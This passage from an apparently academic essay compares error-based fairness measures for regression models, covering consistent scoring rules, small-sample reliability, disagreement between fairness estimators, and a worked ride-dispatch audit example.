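7. *Avoidable error.* The result is perfect when every prediction is as good as the available information allows.
8. *Reliability.* With few observations the result is still right on average, and it does not change merely because the auditor divides the same units into different groups.

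### Harm, units and small values

Prediction errors matter because of their effects on people, so an auditor should first write the harm as a function of the prediction and the true value. The variance of percentage errors does not measure this harm. In the Manhattan simulation, one forecast made waiting times more even but barely changed that variance.

The measure in *Intersectional Divergence* (2025) accounts for part of the harm an error causes. The analyst decides how relevant each range of true values is, and the measure compares subgroups' squared errors at each level of relevance. This helps if, say, errors on very sick patients matter most. But squaring hides whether a prediction was too high or too low. The formula also adds up squared errors instead of averaging them, so an auditor has to adjust for group size before comparing a large group with a small one.

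A score meets the requirement on units of measurement if it is *homogeneous*, which means that multiplying the prediction and the true value by *c* multiplies the score by a fixed power of *c*. Changing dollars to cents then multiplies every score by the same factor and preserves their order. The log error ln(1 + *ŷ*) − ln(1 + *y*) is not homogeneous, which is why changing the currency unit could reverse the order of two patients' errors. MAPE is homogeneous but fails the requirement on small values.

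### Direction and levelling down

MAE violates the requirement on direction because it ignores whether a prediction is too high or too low. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) describes the same problem in classification. A system that sorts patients into routine, urgent and emergency cases can be right for 85% of every group, yet its mistakes can be more dangerous for one group, for example if it sends that group's emergency patients to routine care.

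In regression the repair is easy. If an auditor reports the mean signed error (ME) next to the MAE, anyone can work out how much of the error lies on each side:

average over-prediction = (MAE + ME) / 2

average under-prediction = (MAE − ME) / 2

Levelling down, which means making errors more equal by making predictions worse for the groups with smaller errors, is harder to avoid. Any measure that reaches its best value exactly when all groups have equal errors must sometimes improve when this happens.

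*A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) studies a large family of fairness measures. Adding the same amount to everyone's outcome leaves each of these measures unchanged, and doubling every outcome doubles it. With two groups, every measure in the family equals a constant times the absolute gap between them. An auditor comparing two groups therefore gains nothing by choosing a more elaborate measure from this family.

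### Truthful predictions

As the die example showed, the best single forecast depends on the error measure. Let *F* be the distribution of the outcome *Y*, let *T*(*F*) be the number the user wants, such as the mean, and let *S*(*x*, *y*) be the score for forecasting *x* when the outcome is *y*, with lower scores better. Gneiting calls *S* *consistent* for *T* if

E[*S*(*T*(*F*), *Y*)] ≤ E[*S*(*x*, *Y*)]

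for every forecast *x* and every distribution *F* under consideration. It is *strictly consistent* if no other forecast does equally well. According to *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021), strictly consistent scores reward forecasters for reporting the requested number truthfully.

Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median, but percentage error is consistent for neither. In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset, a forecaster who knew in advance that MAPE would be the score, and so predicted one ten-billionth every day, had a MAPE of 100%. The forecaster who gave the correct mean had a MAPE of about 26 million percent.

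Weighting errors by size does not have to cause this. Under mild conditions, a score is consistent for the mean if and only if it has the form

*S*(*x*, *y*) = φ(*y*) − φ(*x*) − φ′(*x*)(*y* − *x*)

where φ is a convex function. Squared error is the case φ(*x*) = *x*². The table compares it with two other scores of this form, both for positive forecasts. For a forecast *x* close to the true mean *m*, the last column shows roughly how the expected score rises above its minimum.

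| Score | Finite when *y* = 0? | Rise is proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| (*x* − *y*)² | yes | (*x* − *m*)² |
| *y* ln(*y*/*x*) − *y* + *x* | yes | (*x* − *m*)² / *m* |
| *y*/*x* − ln(*y*/*x*) − 1 | no | (*x* − *m*)² / *m*² |

These scores are the squares of errors scaled with exponents of 0, 0.5 and 1. An auditor who cares about relative error can therefore replace MAPE with the score in the bottom row, which still favours predicting the mean. The score in the middle row is a compromise that also works for zones with no requests.

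Dividing an error by the outcome *y* changes which forecast scores best. For a fair die, dividing the squared error by *y*² lowers the best forecast from 3.5 to about 1.64. Dividing by something known beforehand, such as last year's demand, doesn't change the best forecast because the weight is the same for every possible outcome.

No consistent score exists for some targets, such as the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, which banks use to measure risk. Gneiting agrees with the common advice to report several accuracy measures, but only if all of them are consistent for the same target. MAE and RMSE do not meet this condition, because the best forecast is the median under MAE and the mean under RMSE.

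### Avoidable error and small samples

The weighted MAPE violates the requirement on avoidable error, as the M5 sales data showed. Tichy and colleagues distinguish between comparing two models on the same data and comparing one model's results on different data. Unavoidable noise rarely misleads in the first comparison, because it affects both models alike, but it can dominate the second. They consider an error of about 70% excellent for a product that sells once a day, and an error of 20% disappointing for one that sells 100 times a day. Most fairness audits are of the second kind, because they compare one model's errors across groups.

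The uncorrected variance and the gap between the best and worst groups both fail the reliability requirement, because chance alone makes groups look unequal. Lum and colleagues warn that a developer may respond to this apparent inequality by retraining the model with fairness constraints, which can make it less useful for every group. The problem grows as auditors look at combinations of characteristics. In US census data often used to test fairness methods, some combinations of race and gender contain fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one. Leaving out small groups would make the figures steadier but would also exclude people who may already be marginalised.

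*Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) advises against comparing uncorrected figures across different groupings, because the upward bias depends on how the auditor forms the groups. A group can also contain less useful data than its size suggests. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on clinical risk models, points out that a gap in true-positive rates depends on the number of positive cases in the smaller group. Similarly, a percentage error that skips nights without requests depends on the number of nights that remain.

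An estimate of the gap between groups, with an interval around it, is more informative than a significance test for both small and large samples. Gursoy and Kakadiaris calculate that ten units, five in each group, are enough for their test to reach the 1% level. This holds only if the two groups differ about as much as the data allow, so a test on ten units would miss most real disparities. With large samples, the test can flag even small differences. Each COVID-19 model in their study had at least 44,000 forecasts, and all five failed the test, although Gursoy and Kakadiaris describe most of the differences in variance as small and possibly unimportant.

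### Eight measures compared

The table applies the requirements to eight measures. The three gaps are the differences between two groups in MAE, in MAPE and in the average size of the log ratio. The three variances are how much the same kinds of error vary across units. Worst-group error is the highest MAE of any group. Excess error is the largest amount by which any group's mean squared error exceeds the lowest achievable one.

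| | Absolute gap | Percentage gap | Log-ratio gap | Variance of absolute errors | Variance of percentage errors | Variance of log ratios | Worst-group error | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | depends | depends | depends | no | no | no | depends | no |
| Units of measurement | partly | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | partly | partly |
| Small values | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
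| Direction | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| No levelling down | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Truthfulness | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Avoidable error | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Reliability | partly | no | partly | partly | no | partly | no | no |

Several of these cells are debatable. On harm, the entries for the three gaps and the worst-group error depend on whether harm grows with the error in dollars or with the error as a share of what people have. The variances get a plain "no" because they don't show which group is worse off. Excess error also fails because the whole error affects people, not just the avoidable part.

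"Partly" in the row on units means that changing the unit never changes the order of groups and models, but a fixed limit such as 5,000 is meaningless without a unit.

Log ratios inflate errors on small values much less than percentages do. A forecast of 1.01 for a true value of 0.01 is off by 10,000%, but its log ratio is only 4.6. Log ratios still fail because they are infinite at zero. Absolute error stays finite at zero, although very large units can dominate it, much as tiny ones dominate MAPE.

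The absolute gap fails on truthfulness, although absolute error is consistent for the median, because two groups with different noise have different MAEs even when every forecast is the true median. A model can close that gap by forecasting worse for the easier group. Worst-group error passes only if the median is what users need. Excess error passes because a model that predicts every true mean has no excess in any group, but it would fail on levelling down if we rewarded a small gap between the groups' excesses instead of a low maximum.

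The signed difference between the MAEs of two groups chosen in advance is reliable in the sense that it is right on average, however small the groups are. Dividing the units into groups differently can still change it. The variances of absolute errors and log ratios are reliable only with the correction for chance and several observations of each unit. Excess error is not reliable because the lowest achievable error is hardest to estimate for small groups.

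Excess error meets the most criteria, but choosing a measure by that count would be a mistake, because excess error fails the criterion on harm, which is arguably the reason to run the audit.

### Which requirements collide

No measure could meet every criterion in the table and also treat equal errors as the ideal, because that ideal is incompatible with a ban on levelling down. A strict egalitarian would drop the ban, while critics of levelling down would drop the ideal and focus on the worst-served group instead. Focusing on that group seems right whenever the errors do real damage.

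The requirements on units and small values conflict if we read the first one strictly. When the true value is zero, a completely scale-free metric gives the same score to a forecast of 1 ride and a forecast of 1,000. The fairly clear practical answer is to give up strict freedom from scale and add a floor, stated as an amount, as the standard for glucose meters does.

Measuring harm and rewarding truthful forecasts conflict less than they appear to. If harm were proportional to percentage error, the low forecasts that minimise MAPE would be the least harmful ones. In the earlier example, that would mean sending 3.8 drivers to a noisy zone that averages 10 requests. A dispatcher who finds this unacceptable has good evidence that percentage error does not describe the harm. Working out the best forecast under a proposed harm function is therefore a useful check on that function.

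The most serious dispute is over whether the metric should count only avoidable error. Developers would keep this requirement because nobody can fairly blame them for chance. The people affected would drop it because they bear the whole error, and better data might have reduced the part attributed to chance.

Auditors can satisfy both sides by reporting both excess error and total error. If they can report only one, total error seems the safer choice, because without it they can mistake a badly served group for a well-served one.

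### When estimators of one criterion disagree

Even after choosing a criterion, an auditor may not be able to measure it reliably. The study of density-ratio methods that Almajed and colleagues presented at the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) is the clearest evidence of this. It covers three criteria:

- independence, which requires predictions to be unrelated to group membership;
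- separation, which requires the same among people with equal true values;
- sufficiency, which requires true values to be unrelated to group membership among people with equal predictions.

One way to estimate them is to train a classifier to guess each person's group from the prediction, the true value or both. If the classifier does no better than chance, the criterion holds. Almajed and colleagues swapped one classifier for another. The table gives the rank correlations between the two sets of scores for the 22 models, on datasets of about 20,000 law students, 2,000 communities and 1,300 insurance customers, in that order.

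| Criterion | Logistic regression and lasso | Logistic regression and polynomial kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1.00, 0.93, 0.94 | 0.15, −0.35, 0.13 |
| Separation | 1.00, 0.94, 0.93 | 0.39, −0.07, −0.02 |
| Sufficiency | 0.99, 1.00, 0.87 | −0.36, −0.19, −0.37 |

Lasso is a slight variation on logistic regression, so their agreement is not surprising. The polynomial kernel lets the classifier draw curved boundaries, and its ranking of the models is almost unrelated to the other two rankings.

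*On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks* (Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad, 2024), an earlier study, found similar inconsistency between entirely different methods. Two ways of measuring separation, compared on the same datasets, had correlations of 0.86, 0.64 and −0.17. Some other pairs of methods agreed closely, such as two ways of measuring independence, which had correlations of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.90.

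One likely cause is that the score depends on the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the classifier's probability that someone belongs to a group. When *p* rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, the odds increase from 999 to 9,999. For one model of community crime rates, 112 probabilities were above 0.999 and the independence score was 79.78. Capping the probabilities at 0.99 reduced the score to 8.19, and capping them at 0.9 reduced it to 0.94.

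To see which classifiers were right, Almajed and colleagues created 40 datasets for which they could calculate the true score. Where the two groups were furthest apart, logistic regression still ranked the datasets almost correctly (a correlation of 0.96), but the polynomial kernel did not (−0.21). However, they drew both groups from bell curves of equal width, a case that logistic regression fits perfectly, so its success there is little evidence of how it would perform on real data. Capping the probabilities brought the classifiers into close agreement on these artificial datasets but had mixed effects on the real ones.

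They recommend using several measures, which would show whether the measures disagree but not which one to believe. Where the question allows it, a better response is to compare average errors, which requires no classifier, although it answers a different question. Shrinking the gap in errors need not bring the groups' predictions closer together, although Hu and colleagues argue that it does. A perfect model has no gap in errors, yet its predictions differ between groups as much as the true values do.

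### A reporting procedure

Since no single number meets all the requirements, an audit should report a small set of them:

1. Write down who is harmed, and how much, when a prediction is too high or too low.
2. Sort the units into bands by predicted value. Tichy and colleagues suggest about five bands for each factor of ten.
3. For every group in every band, report the mean signed error and the MAE, in the original measure and as a share of the average true value, with intervals.
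4. Compare each MAE with a baseline, ideally the lowest achievable error.
5. Calculate each group's average scaled error for several exponents between 0 and 1, and report where the verdict flips.

Suppose a ride company forecasts nightly requests in each of 80 zones, 40 north of a river and 40 south of it. It sends each zone one driver per forecast request, and each driver takes one request. When requests exceed the forecast, the harm to residents is the number of people left without a ride. Idle drivers cost the company money but don't harm residents.

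The forecast is 4 for every quiet zone and 100 for every busy one. The table gives the expected averages if demand varies only by chance around each night's true mean. The 95% intervals are for 100 nights of data, with each whole night counted as one independent observation.

| Zones | Number | Average requests | Mean signed error | MAE | Lowest MAE for Poisson demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, north | 30 | 4 | 0 ± 0.6 (0% ± 15%) | 3.12 ± 0.07 (78% ± 2%) | 1.56 |
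| Quiet, south | 10 | 4 | 0 ± 0.1 (0% ± 3%) | 1.56 ± 0.08 (39% ± 2%) | 1.56 |
| Busy, north | 10 | 100 | 0 ± 0.6 (0% ± 0.6%) | 7.97 ± 0.4 (8% ± 0.4%) | 7.97 |
| Busy, south | 30 | 100 | 0 ± 0.4 (0% ± 0.4%) | 7.97 ± 0.2 (8% ± 0.2%) | 7.97 |

Without the bands, the two measures rank the regions in opposite order. The average MAE is 4.3 requests in the north and 6.4 in the south, while the average percentage error is 61% in the north and 16% in the south. If each error is divided by the unit's size raised to an exponent, the south has the larger average error when the exponent is below 0.22, and the north does when it is above 0.22.

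Within the demand bands, the model is equally accurate on both sides of the river in busy zones, but in quiet zones its error is twice as large in the north as in the south. Because average demand in the quiet zones is the same on both sides, this ratio holds for every exponent. The south looked worse in absolute terms only because it has more busy zones.

The baseline shows a problem specific to the northern forecasts. Suppose the auditor looks at individual nights and finds that a ferry runs every other night. Quiet northern zones average 7 requests when the ferry runs and 1 when it doesn't, but the model has no ferry timetable. With the data the model has, the lowest achievable MAE is 3.06, so an auditor who measured only excess error would find almost nothing to fix.

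With the timetable, the company can send 7 drivers on ferry nights and 1 on other nights. This takes no more drivers on average, but it cuts the number of people left without a ride in each quiet northern zone from 1.56 to 0.71 a night. Nobody else is worse off, so the company should make the change whichever scale it prefers.

Every forecast is now as good as chance allows, but the measures still conflict. The north has a lower average MAE than the south (3.1 against 6.4) but a higher average percentage error (28% against 16%), and the ranking of the two regions reverses at 0.56. This time the bands show no fault in the model. Quiet zones have more noise relative to their demand, and most of them are in the north.

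Suppose the company can afford one extra driver, and has to choose between a quiet northern zone and a busy zone.

| | Quiet northern zone | Busy zone |
|---|---|---|
| People left without a ride each night | 0.71 | 3.99 |
| Share of requests unserved | 18% | 4.0% |
| Extra people served by one more driver | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Share unserved afterwards | 9% | 3.5% |

Sending the driver to the busy zone would leave the fewest people without a ride, but sending the driver to the quiet zone would make residents' chances of getting one more equal, because a request there is more than four times as likely to go unserved. The company still has to decide which of these aims matters more, even though it knows everything relevant about its forecasts.
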